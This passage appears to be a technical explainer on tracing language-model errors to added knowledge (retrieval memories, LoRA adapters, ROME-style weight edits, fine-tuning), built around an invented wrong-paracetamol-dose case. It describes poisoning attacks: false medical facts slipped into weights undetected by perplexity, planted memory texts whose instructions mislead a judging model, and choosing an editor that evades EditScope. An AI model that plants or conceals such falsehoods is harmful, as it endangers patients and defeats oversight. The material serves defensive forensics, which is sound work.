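# Tracing a language model's errors to injected knowledge: attribution through memories, adapters and weight edits

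## What is injected knowledge, and what would count as tracing an error to it?

Injected knowledge is information or behaviour that people add to a language model after its main training. For example, a hospital may add its own drug list, or a company may add last month's news. The model before these additions is called the base model. A deployed system can contain many additions, made by different teams in different months. When it gives a wrong answer, someone has to work out which addition, if any, caused the error. This task is called attribution, which means tracing an output to a particular cause.

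### Weights, layers and gradients

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are arranged in matrices (rectangular tables), which are grouped into a stack of layers. The model converts the text into lists of numbers, and each layer uses its weights to transform those lists before passing them to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. The model computes new activations for each question but uses the same weights.

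Most large language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part mixes in information from other positions in the text. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the feed-forward part as adding information stored in its own weights. This is why people who want to change a single fact in a model so often edit the feed-forward matrices.

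During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted each text. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of texts. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Thousands of examples therefore change the same weights, and the weights contain no record of which examples changed them.

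### Four routes into a trained model

The survey *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) sorts injection methods into retrieval at question time, knowledge written into the model's parameters, adapters, and optimised prompts. For tracing errors, it is better to also separate edits to a single fact from full rounds of fine-tuning. Both change the parameters, but they leave very different evidence. Prompts matter less, since an operator can usually read them.

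An external memory is a store of texts or records outside the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches entries that look relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, tested this with 117 recent news articles and 468 questions about them, using a Llama-2 model whose training data ended before the events. Fetching the single best-matching article worked almost as well as giving the model the right article, but fetching five short chunks worked clearly worse. An error with this method may therefore come from a bad entry, or from a good entry that the search program missed or cut in the wrong place.

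A weight edit is a small computed change to existing weights, meant to alter one fact. Wang and colleagues write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and the edit as a swap of the object, (s, r, o → o*). A good edit should hold when the question is reworded (generality) and leave unrelated answers unchanged (locality). In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could insert false medical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. They tested 1,025 such facts. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change, so a hospital that ran only general tests would have missed the false facts.

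An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained for one purpose and added to a frozen base model. The commonest kind is LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It replaces a weight matrix W by

$$W' = W + BA$$

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training leaves W alone and adjusts only B and A. Since B starts out as all zeros, so does the product BA, and the adapted model begins exactly where the base model stood. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, which changes nothing in the argument.)

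The adapter needs only r × (d + k) new numbers for each matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension and uses rank 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter therefore needs 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 new numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

An operator can store BA separately from W and add their results each time the model runs, so that the adapter can be switched off. The operator can also merge the adapter by storing only the sum W'. Merging saves time on each run and, as Hu and colleagues point out, anyone who still has B and A can subtract their product from W' to recover W. Someone who has neither B and A nor a copy of W can't tell from W' alone what the adapter contributed.

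Even a tiny adapter can hold many facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained rank-1 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on facts it had previously failed to produce, and the model learned 500 of them completely. They then tested it on 21,036 questions to see what else had changed. After training on just ten new facts, with no other material mixed in, the score for knowledge that got worse was 0.245, compared with 0.021 for knowledge that improved. An adapter can therefore cause errors on subjects unrelated to the facts it was trained on.

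The fourth route is further fine-tuning, which in its full form may change every weight in the model. It also tends to need repetition. Abonizio and colleagues got only modest gains from training on the 117 articles as they stood, and much better ones after adding many rewordings of each. A single fact learned this way may come from twenty or so texts, which makes it harder to trace an error to its source. The routes also overlap. An adapter is trained on examples, so a fault in it may come from one line in its training set.

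### A wrong dose

In an invented case, a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) for an adult. The assistant answers 8,000 milligrams, twice the usual limit of 4,000. The error is plausible, since Han and colleagues use a raised limit for the same drug as an example.

Five explanations are possible. The assistant may have fetched a ward note with a typo in it. An engineer may have edited the weights to update the guidance on another drug and accidentally changed the figure for this one. An adapter for writing discharge letters may have shifted the figure. The hospital's fine-tuning set may contain a bad example, such as an exam question whose wrong option is no longer marked as wrong. Or the base model may have had the figure wrong before anything was added.

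People who ask "What caused this?" may want to know different things. The hospital's IT department mostly wants to know which component is at fault (the memory, the edit or the adapter), because it can switch a component off. The people who prepared the fine-tuning data want to know which training example caused the error. An interpretability researcher may want to know which layers or groups of activations carried the wrong figure to the answer. A safety officer needs to know whether the addition supplied one false number for one drug or taught the model to double doses generally, since that determines how many other answers to check.

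Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. Finding the layer that carries the wrong figure does not show who put it there, and identifying the adapter does not show what it contains. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers study attribution to input features, to training data and to internal parts of the model in separate fields, with different terms for similar ideas. They argue that the methods differ more in what they examine than in how they work, since all three fields disturb something and measure the result, follow gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the behaviour. This is largely right about technique, but it is less useful to the hospital, whose first question is about whole additions, a unit between a single neuron and a single training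 text.

### Attribution as a counterfactual claim

To blame the ward note is to claim that without it the answer would have been different. Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, the claim is best put in terms of frequency:

$$\text{effect of } c = P(\text{error with } c) - P(\text{error without } c)$$

Suppose the assistant gives the wrong dose in 90 of 100 runs with the note and in 5 of 100 without it. The note then accounts for 85 percentage points of the error rate. If the rate stays at 90% without the note, the note had no effect on this answer, even if its text is wrong. Removing or switching off a component to see how the output changes is called ablation, and it is the most direct test for a separate component.

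A training example can't be switched off once the model is trained, so the corresponding quantity is the leave-one-out effect, the change in behaviour if someone retrained the model without that example. *GUDA* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, extends the idea to groups of examples by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained on everything except the group. It describes this as a comparison between models, which is weaker than a full causal account of one particular output. Measuring the leave-one-out effect takes a lot of compute, and Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions require retraining hundreds of models. The measurement is also noisy, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list this sensitivity among the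 reasons to doubt leave-one-out as a target. Influence functions are designed to avoid the retraining by estimating the effect from gradients.

The counterfactual definition also has a well-known problem with redundant causes. If the ward note and the discharge-letter adapter would each produce the wrong dose without the other, removing either one alone leaves the error in place. Both ablations then show zero effect, which could lead to the false conclusion that neither source matters. The twenty rewordings of a news article raise the same difficulty in training data, since deleting one leaves nineteen. The definition can also give two sources full credit for the same error. This happens if the adapter only makes the assistant rely on notes over its own knowledge and the note is wrong, because removing either one corrects the answer.

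The remedy is to test combinations of causes. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the difference a cause makes over all the sets of other causes it could join, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a way to capture such interactions. When two causes are each sufficient, it gives each half the credit. With the note, the edit, the adapter and the fine-tuning example, there are only 16 combinations to run, provided each can be removed. With n training examples there are 2ⁿ, and nearly every one needs its own training run.

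### Removing an addition now, and never having made it

"Without the adapter" can mean today's system with the adapter removed, or the system the hospital would have today if nobody had ever trained the adapter.

These are the same if nothing has changed since the adapter was added, because subtracting BA gives back W, the matrix the hospital would have had without it. Suppose instead that the hospital merged the adapter and then fine-tuned the result, adding a change D. The weights are now W + BA + D, and subtracting the adapter leaves W + D. But fine-tuning produced D with the adapter in place. Without the adapter, the same fine-tuning examples would have produced different gradients and a different change, D′. No training run ever produced the model W + D, and it may make mistakes of its own.

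*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap for training data. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain texts from a trained model. It usually aims for "retrain equivalence", which means the model should behave as if it had been retrained from scratch without those texts. The paper's theorem concerns a simple linear model trained in two stages. One copy trains on dataset A and then B, another trains on B and then A, and both then go through the same unlearning steps. Past a certain point, the squared difference between their predictions is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where t is the number of steps and ρ is positive. Because this difference grows exponentially with t, the two copies cannot both stay close to a single retrained model.

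The effect also appeared in real language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had it unlearn the same dataset each time. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% across the orders. In the smallest Llama model, with the simplest unlearning method, the log-probability of the targeted responses fell by 7.9 when that dataset had come first and by only 0.18 when it had come last. Their result covers methods that use only the data to be forgotten, not those that also use the retained data or prepare for removal during training.

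For the hospital, the two readings come out like this:

| Candidate cause | Removing it now | Never having made it |
|---|---|---|
| Note in external memory | Delete the note and ask again | The same, unless later notes draw on it |
| Weight edit | Put the old values back | Redo every later edit and training run from the unedited model |
| Adapter | Switch it off, or subtract BA after a merge | The same, unless later training ran with the adapter in place |
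| Fine-tuning example | Unlearning, which only approximates removal | Retrain without the example |
| Base model | Not possible; strip off all additions and see whether the error remains | Start from a different base model |

Which reading matters depends on the purpose. Someone who has to repair the assistant by tonight needs to know what removing the addition does now. To decide who is responsible, investigators need to know what would have happened if nobody had made the addition, and a clean ablation does not always show that.

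### Resemblance is not cause

Most people would look for the source of the wrong dose by searching the hospital's records for "8,000" and stopping at the first hit. This finds a text that agrees with the error but may not have caused it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution, and they call finding a source that influenced the output contributive attribution. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "Could this source support the claim?" from "Did this source cause the claim?", and notes that a checker which sees only the finished text can be used to answer only the first question.

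The model's own citations do not reliably show where an answer came from either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes post-rationalization, in which a model produces an answer without relying on the retrieved documents and then searches them for support. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still there. The same thing happened to 52 of 371 claims (about one in seven) on one set of Wikipedia-based questions, but to only 2.9% of claims on a set drawn from web pages. The test is not conclusive, because the model could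 have used the pasted words on the second run. But it shows that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

Likewise, the training texts that most influence a model's answer may not state the fact in question. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a chosen text and measured how much the probability of a correct fact rose. Texts found by matching words raised it by 0.41% on average, and sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%. Texts chosen by a gradient-based method raised it by 0.90%, though many of them did not state the fact. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the method's top-ranked text was about a professor who shared only the first name. These figures measure influence only indirectly, because an extra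 step at the end of training is not the same as leaving a text out from the start. They are still a reason not to blame a fine-tuning example for an error just because it mentions paracetamol.

### Why tests use planted causes

Scoring an attribution method requires errors whose true cause is known. Experimenters therefore insert a false fact or a faulty adapter themselves and check whether the method identifies it as the cause.

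Planting facts to test attribution takes some care. Jiao and colleagues found that earlier tests of fact tracing rewarded plain word matching, because the supporting texts shared their wording with the question. They corrupted the texts, for instance by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a coherent falsehood and the shared words no longer revealed the answer. Simple word search had often won under the old tests, but gradient-based methods mostly beat it under the new one. Sindlinger and colleagues also check that the supposed cause is a real one. They split the training texts into those with some property and those without it, train one model on all the texts and another only on those without the property, and keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong. They then test whether an attribution method ranks the texts with that property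 highly.

The test also needs a run with nothing planted. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model already cited for some other sentence. The model cited these passages 100% of the time without the planted words, because the passages had been chosen that way, and 79 to 90% of the time with them. If anything, planting the words made the model less likely to cite the passages. The 2024 study of citation faithfulness reported 55% for passages of this kind without such a control, so that number is hard to interpret.

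Tests with planted causes have a bias that no control removes, because the experimenter plants something separable, such as a false fact in known texts or an adapter with a known fault. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a property carried by particular examples rather than one that emerges from many together. Real errors may not have such separable causes. A method that misses a planted cause is therefore unlikely to do better on the hospital's wrong dose, but finding a planted cause may be easier than tracing a real error.

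## Can an error be traced to one entry in a separate memory?

An external memory is the easiest addition to investigate because every entry has an address, the search program can log what it fetched, and an operator can delete an entry without changing the model's weights. If a single ward note written by a person caused the wrong paracetamol dose, the hospital should be able to show it within about a day. Tracing is much harder when a language model writes and rewrites the notes, as it does in many recent assistants.

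### Delete the note and ask again

In the basic test, an ablation, the investigator removes one of the notes that the search program fetched for the nurse's question and compares the error rates. *ConMem* (2026) applies this test to assistants that remember their users. The assistant answers once with a memory and once without it. The settings are identical and neither run includes the earlier conversation, so the memory is the only difference. Answers also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to memory, so the method scores answer quality separately from whether the memory changed the answer.

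In one example from *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026), the testers delete the record "Emma lives in Chicago" from the memory and ask again where Emma lives. The system should now have no answer. As a control, they also change a part of the memory unrelated to the question. The hospital could do the same by deleting a note about wound dressings. If the dose changes as often after that as after deleting the paracetamol note, the changes are only noise.

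Deleting a note can also change which other notes the assistant sees. A search program usually fetches a fixed number of notes, say five, so if one is deleted, the sixth takes its place. The second run then shows the effect of replacing the suspect note, rather than only removing it. If the sixth note contains a copy of the typo, the error remains, and the suspect note appears not to have caused it. The investigator can instead take the note out of the prompt without searching again, but that does not show what the assistant will do if the hospital deletes the note.

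A log of fetched notes is not enough to trace an error to one entry, because a model can ignore notes in its prompt. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences. They asked about each preference directly, then set a task in which it should have mattered, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. The best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, even though it had the whole conversation history in its prompt. Performance was worst on preferences about health and therapy.

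A true note can also cause an error. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) solved in all three attempts without its memory but failed with it. Some of the entries responsible were false, but others were sound and the agent used them where they didn't apply. Notes on measuring melting points included an instruction to wait for a plateau. The agent followed it in a task that only required checking a threshold, and kept waiting after it had the answer. Deleting such a note would fix the error, but someone still has to decide whether the note or the agent's use of it needs changing.

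### Finding planted texts among millions

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method for finding texts that an attacker has planted in a large memory. The method starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. The investigator needs access to the stored texts, but not to the internals of the search program or the language model.

To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks all the texts by their similarity to the question and splits the ranking into groups of five. It gives the model the question with one group at a time, and a second model checks whether the reported error comes back. It repeats this down the ranking until half of the groups tested fail to reproduce the error, which typically leaves a few dozen texts.

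The second step gives each remaining text u three scores. ES is its similarity to the question, as the search program measures it. SC is how well a small stand-in model predicts the question after reading the text. GC is how probable the stand-in finds the wrong answer after reading the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale and averages them:

$$RS(u) = \frac{ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)}{3}$$

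Finally, a clustering program divides the texts into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average.

The main tests used five sets of questions, memories of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and nine kinds of attack, each of which planted five texts per question. RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the innocent texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones, taking about two seconds per error. These scores only show that a text looks like a planted one. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by deleting the flagged texts and asking the questions again, which cut the attacks' success rate from 69–100% to at most 1%.

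Deleting texts one at a time would have run into the problem of redundant causes, since the search program could fetch five texts that all supported the same false claim. This may be part of the reason why ContextCite and AttriBoT, two methods that estimate how much an answer depends on each piece of the prompt, reached accuracies of at most 76% and 69% in the same tests. The RAGOrigin team attributes their poor results to reliance on a single measure. It also matters to check texts beyond those logged as fetched. When the researchers limited RAGOrigin to the five fetched texts, it missed up to 80% of the planted ones, probably because it splits the texts into two groups and so labels some of them harmless even when all five are planted.

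RAGOrigin also classified 96 to 100% of texts correctly when two texts caused an error jointly. In the example, one text says that Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive in 2024, that Sam Altman will be in 2026, and that the current year is 2024. The other tells the model to answer only for 2026. The first text alone does not cause an error, but the two together produce the wrong name. RAGOrigin does not measure this combined effect. But the researchers had put the target question at the start of every planted text so that the search program would find it, and this also raises the similarity scores. Two genuine ward notes that mislead only when read together would not start with the question, so their scores would not be raised in this way.

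For the same reason, an ordinary typo is probably harder to find than a planted lie. The faulty ward note is no more similar to the nurse's question than the correct notes on paracetamol are, so only the third score could distinguish it from them. Using any one score alone reduced accuracy on the hardest attacks to around 90%.

The clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, so it will flag some texts even when none of them caused the error. To guard against this, the investigator can first ask the model the question without any memory. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the method attributes the error to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this check on 100 errors per question set with nothing planted, and it correctly identified 97% of them. But if the base model would have answered 8,000 milligrams anyway, the check clears a ward note that gives the same figure, even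 though the note is false and still needs correcting. RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports, since someone could report a correct answer as wrong to get good documents deleted. The researchers recommend that a person review the result before any text is deleted.

### When a model writes the notes

Many assistants now keep their own notes. They extract facts from each conversation, merge them with older notes, and later answer from the merged version. A mistake can enter at any of these steps and go unnoticed for weeks. Deleting the original note doesn't remove a summary a model has since made from it.

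In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added code to four memory systems to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. These records form a graph that an investigator can use to follow a fact from the user's message through each version of a note to the final answer. The researchers use the graph to look for what they call the "earliest decisive faulty operation". An operation is decisive if everything before it worked correctly and correcting its output, with every later step also working, would have produced the right answer.

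Their test set contains 160 real failures, in which annotators from the research team marked the faulty operation. In the main method, a language model receives the question and the right answer, finds the messages most likely to contain the relevant facts, and follows them downstream one operation at a time. A variant lets the model search all the operations by keyword. The baseline gives the model the log as plain text. The table shows how often each approach named exactly the operation that the annotators had marked, using GPT-5.4:

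| Memory system | Following the graph | Keyword search | Reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context (notes kept in the prompt) | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| RAG | 66% | 88% | 53% |
| Mem0 | 59% | 55% | 5% |
| EverMemOS | 8% | 35% | 18% |
| All four | 38% | 46% | 19% |

Keyword search tends to jump to the last steps, so it works well where most faults lie in fetching or answering. Following the graph works better where faults arise early, as in Mem0, which extracts facts and keeps updating them. One recurring fault in Mem0 was an update that changed a note's date but not its content. The graph method depends heavily on the model doing the reading, and with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini it found only 14% of the operations. On the three systems other than long context, accuracy rose from 44% to 58% when GPT-5.4 also received a description of the system and the messages known to contain the evidence.

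These verdicts were useful even though many were wrong. When Deng and colleagues used them to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on a set of long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without attribution lowered the score to 44.7%. But the method needs the right answer from the start, and it mainly looks for a single fault. It doesn't correct the suspected operation and rerun the system, which Deng and colleagues think would take too much computation. They also point out that a later step may fail for its own reasons even after the correction.

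Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, did make such corrections. Their system stores conversations that include images. It writes a record, updates it, retrieves records for a question, and answers. It got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. For each failure, the researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer became correct. They traced 394 failures to a stage, with 34% of these starting in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. They could not find a source for the other 73.

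That analysis also requires the right answers, which a hospital won't have when the nurse asks. MemDoctor therefore includes a second procedure in which the model diagnoses its own memory without them:

1. The model lists up to four facts that the question requires and checks whether the retrieved records state them. If they do, but support a different answer, the answering stage is at fault.
2. If a fact is missing, the model looks among the lower-ranked records that the search left out. Finding it there points to retrieval.
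3. If it is still missing, the model looks in earlier versions of the records. Finding it there points to an update that lost it.
4. Otherwise the fault lies in the original writing, and the model rewrites the record from the conversation.

The system accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. It then repairs the faulty stage and answers again. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 wrong answers but also made 44 correct answers wrong. Those new errors occurred because the model had to check every answer without knowing which were wrong.

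Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure with a larger model by planting errors in the records and in the retrieval step. They told the model when its answers were wrong and allowed it up to five attempts. It identified the right stage in 67% of 247 failures. False values were the hardest to catch. Without this feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the false-value cases, because the record matched the answer. If a ward note and every summary of it all give 8,000 milligrams, comparing the answer with the memory will only confirm the error. The hospital would need an outside source, such as a drug reference.

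Correct duplicates can also hide a bad record. A planted false value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when something did. A false record may therefore look almost harmless in a test while the duplicates are present, but could become dangerous if someone later removes them.

In the same experiment, Jiang and colleagues also checked for random variation. Replaying a conversation on an altered memory changes later outputs even if every fact stays the same, because each step gets slightly different text. For each change to a record, they therefore ran a control in which they only reordered its sentences. They also undid the planted error at the end and asked again. Of 267 answers that had become wrong, 209 became correct again. Another 55, about a fifth of the total, were chance changes or also occurred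 in the control. Without these checks, the researchers would have wrongly blamed them on the planted errors.

### A model's verdict compared with a rerun

Showing a language model the log and asking what went wrong takes much less computation than running the system again, but the evidence suggests that the model's answers are unreliable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied two agents working on 150 software tasks. They restarted failed runs from intermediate steps to estimate the chance of success at each point, then asked four leading models to mark the mistakes. At 66% of the marked steps, the chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by the other.

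Restarting at the point that Shen and colleagues had located by rerunning raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting where a model judged the mistake to be slightly lowered it. These were coding tasks without a long-term memory, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But the early version of MemDoctor had a similar problem. When its model read the whole record at once, it attributed the error to the answering stage in 74% of first diagnoses, and the resulting repairs worked no better than answering again with more careful analysis.

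Planted texts can mislead a language model that is asked which texts caused an error. RAGForensics, an earlier method that relies on such a model, missed 79% of the texts planted by one attack on one question set and 87% on another. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to instructions in the planted texts.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, want researchers to stop treating such verdicts as causal evidence. They propose that anyone who blames an agent's history should save the agent's state partway through a run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. A method that avoids reruns would first have to be validated against cases with actual reruns. They also give an example of how counting labels can mislead. In a collection of 24,000 agent runs, 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses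 from outside services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure does not by itself show a weakness in how agents handle such responses.

A rerun can also differ from the original run because the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system whose tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed, and saving that position removed the differences. The final results of the tasks were the same throughout, so it is unknown how much this matters for a real agent. But it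 shows why a rerun should include an unchanged copy to compare with the original incident. A company that rents its model over the internet and can't replay a run exactly can instead compare error rates over many runs.

To measure an entry's full effect on an agent that takes actions, the investigator has to start the rerun from a point before the agent read the entry. Suppose the assistant read the false note and sent an order to the pharmacy. If the investigator deletes the note and lets the assistant continue, the order remains and may influence what follows.

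### Editors that keep facts outside the weights

Some methods for editing a model's knowledge also use a separate memory. The best-known example is SERAC, which *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced. It leaves the base model f unchanged and stores each edit as a text. A scope classifier g, itself a small trained model, estimates how likely it is that a question x falls within the scope of a stored edit. SERAC takes the edit with the highest score, z*, and answers as follows:

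$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The counterfactual model, h, is a second small model that answers as if the edit were true. The developers train g on pairs of edits and questions, labelled 1 if the edit applies and 0 if it does not. They train h separately to give the right answer to questions within an edit's scope.

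An investigator can answer some questions directly from a log of the chosen edit, its score and the model that answered. If the base model gave the wrong dose, no stored edit supplied it. But the system may have failed to apply an edit that would have corrected the dose. For example, the hospital may have stored a correction for paracetamol, but the classifier may have failed to match it when the nurse used a brand name. The log would show only that no edit was applied, so the investigator would have to notice that the paracetamol correction was relevant.

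If the counterfactual model answered, the log records which edit it used, but the error could still have several causes. The edit may be false, which someone can check by reading it. The classifier may have wrongly applied a correct edit about ibuprofen to a question about paracetamol. Or the counterfactual model may have misstated a correct and relevant edit. Deleting the edit and asking again shows whether it affected the answer, although the new answer will come from the next-best edit or the base model and may contain its own error.

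A readable list of edits therefore doesn't make the whole system readable, because the classifier and the counterfactual model learned their behaviour from examples. The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) criticises SERAC for relying too heavily on such training data. To explain why the classifier confused two drugs, an investigator would have to look for the responsible training examples, as with any other trained model.

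Other editing methods avoid these extra models. In-context knowledge editing (IKE), which *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested alongside SERAC, puts examples of the edit into the prompt. An investigator can remove them and ask again, as with a ward note. Transformer-Patcher adds a few trained neurons to the model's last feed-forward layer. An operator who keeps track of these neurons can switch them off but can't read them as text. An edit made directly to the existing weights has no separate part to switch off.

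## Can an edit written into the weights be found again?

An investigator can often recover a single edit from the weights alone, and can usually undo it, without any record of the change. This works because the common editing methods leave a strong, regular pattern in the matrix they change, even though the edit only alters numbers among millions of others and leaves no separate entry to read or delete. Once a matrix contains hundreds of edits, the patterns overlap, and some of the resulting errors don't come from any one edit.

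A hospital that edits its own assistant can find those edits much more easily if it keeps the old weight matrix and a dated list of edits. Finding them is harder when someone else edited the model before the hospital downloaded it.

### How ROME writes a fact

The best-studied editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one matrix in the feed-forward part of one layer, treating that matrix as a kind of lookup table. Multiplying the matrix W by a key vector gives a value vector. The key stands for a subject, such as paracetamol, and the value carries what the layer adds about that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can play this role, then applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

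Suppose the hospital wants to lower the stored limit for paracetamol from 4,000 to 3,000 milligrams. ROME would do this in three steps:

1. It runs the model on text that mentions paracetamol and records the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name. This is the key, k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "3,000" when v\* replaces the normal output of the matrix at that point. The search uses gradients, but it adjusts only this vector and leaves the weights alone. It also uses other prompts whose answers should stay the same, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes.
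3. It changes the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change needed to turn the current output, Wk\*, into v\*. The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys collected from ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the edit along directions that ordinary keys use heavily. When the new matrix is multiplied by k\*, the fraction contributes v\* − Wk\*, which added to Wk\* gives exactly v\*.

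The added term has rank one, meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row. It can alter every number in the matrix, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. An investigator who has the old matrix can subtract it from the edited one and see this pattern. The shared row is proportional to C⁻¹k\*, so an investigator who can also estimate C can recover the direction of the key and compare it with the keys of likely subjects, such as every drug on the hospital's list.

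ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. They also did not study numerical knowledge, such as drug doses.

The experiments below include MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. MEMIT extends ROME to write many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that have little effect on existing knowledge. MEND instead trains a small network to turn a gradient into a weight change.

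### Naming the inserted answer

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the investigator has the edited model but neither the original weight matrix nor any hint about which fact changed. Their tracing method, EditScope, trains the rest of the model to decode the edited matrix.

The researchers first make practice edits whose new answers they know, such as changing the maker of the BMW 5 Series to Nissan. They put one edited matrix at a time into the model and give the model five meaningless tokens instead of a question. They then train the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the inserted answer. The five tokens never change, so the model can get the answer only from the edited matrix.

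EditScope was trained on 600 matrices, each with one edit, covering 20 kinds of fact such as birthplace or employer. On 300 new ROME edits of the same kinds, it identified the inserted answer in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With r-ROME, an improved version of ROME, the range was 88.5 to 99.7%. Accuracy fell only slightly on 11 kinds of fact absent from the training set.

Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to overfitting. The editing method fits the new answer so strongly that the edited matrix tends to produce it even without the right question. The results for other editors support this explanation. EditScope identified over 99% of answers inserted with MEND. For MEMIT, the figure was 91% on Qwen2.5 but 66% on Mistral. For AlphaEdit, which avoids this kind of overfitting, it was only 2 to 3%. An attacker who knows about EditScope could therefore choose an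 editor whose insertions it rarely identifies.

The inserted answer is also only one part of the fact. If EditScope returned "8,000", the hospital would still not know which drug the number belonged to, or whether it was a dose. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of fact from the edited matrix. It was right 92 to 99% of the time when choosing between two kinds. With 30 kinds, it was right 65% of the time on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. Neither tool identifies the subject, but knowing the answer and the kind of fact would leave far fewer questions to try.

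The assumption that the old matrix is missing also conflicts with the experiments' design, because all the practice edits start from the unedited matrix. An investigator who had that matrix could subtract it from the suspect model's matrix. Without it, the investigator would have to practise on the suspect model, on top of the unknown edit, and the experiments don't cover that case.

### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

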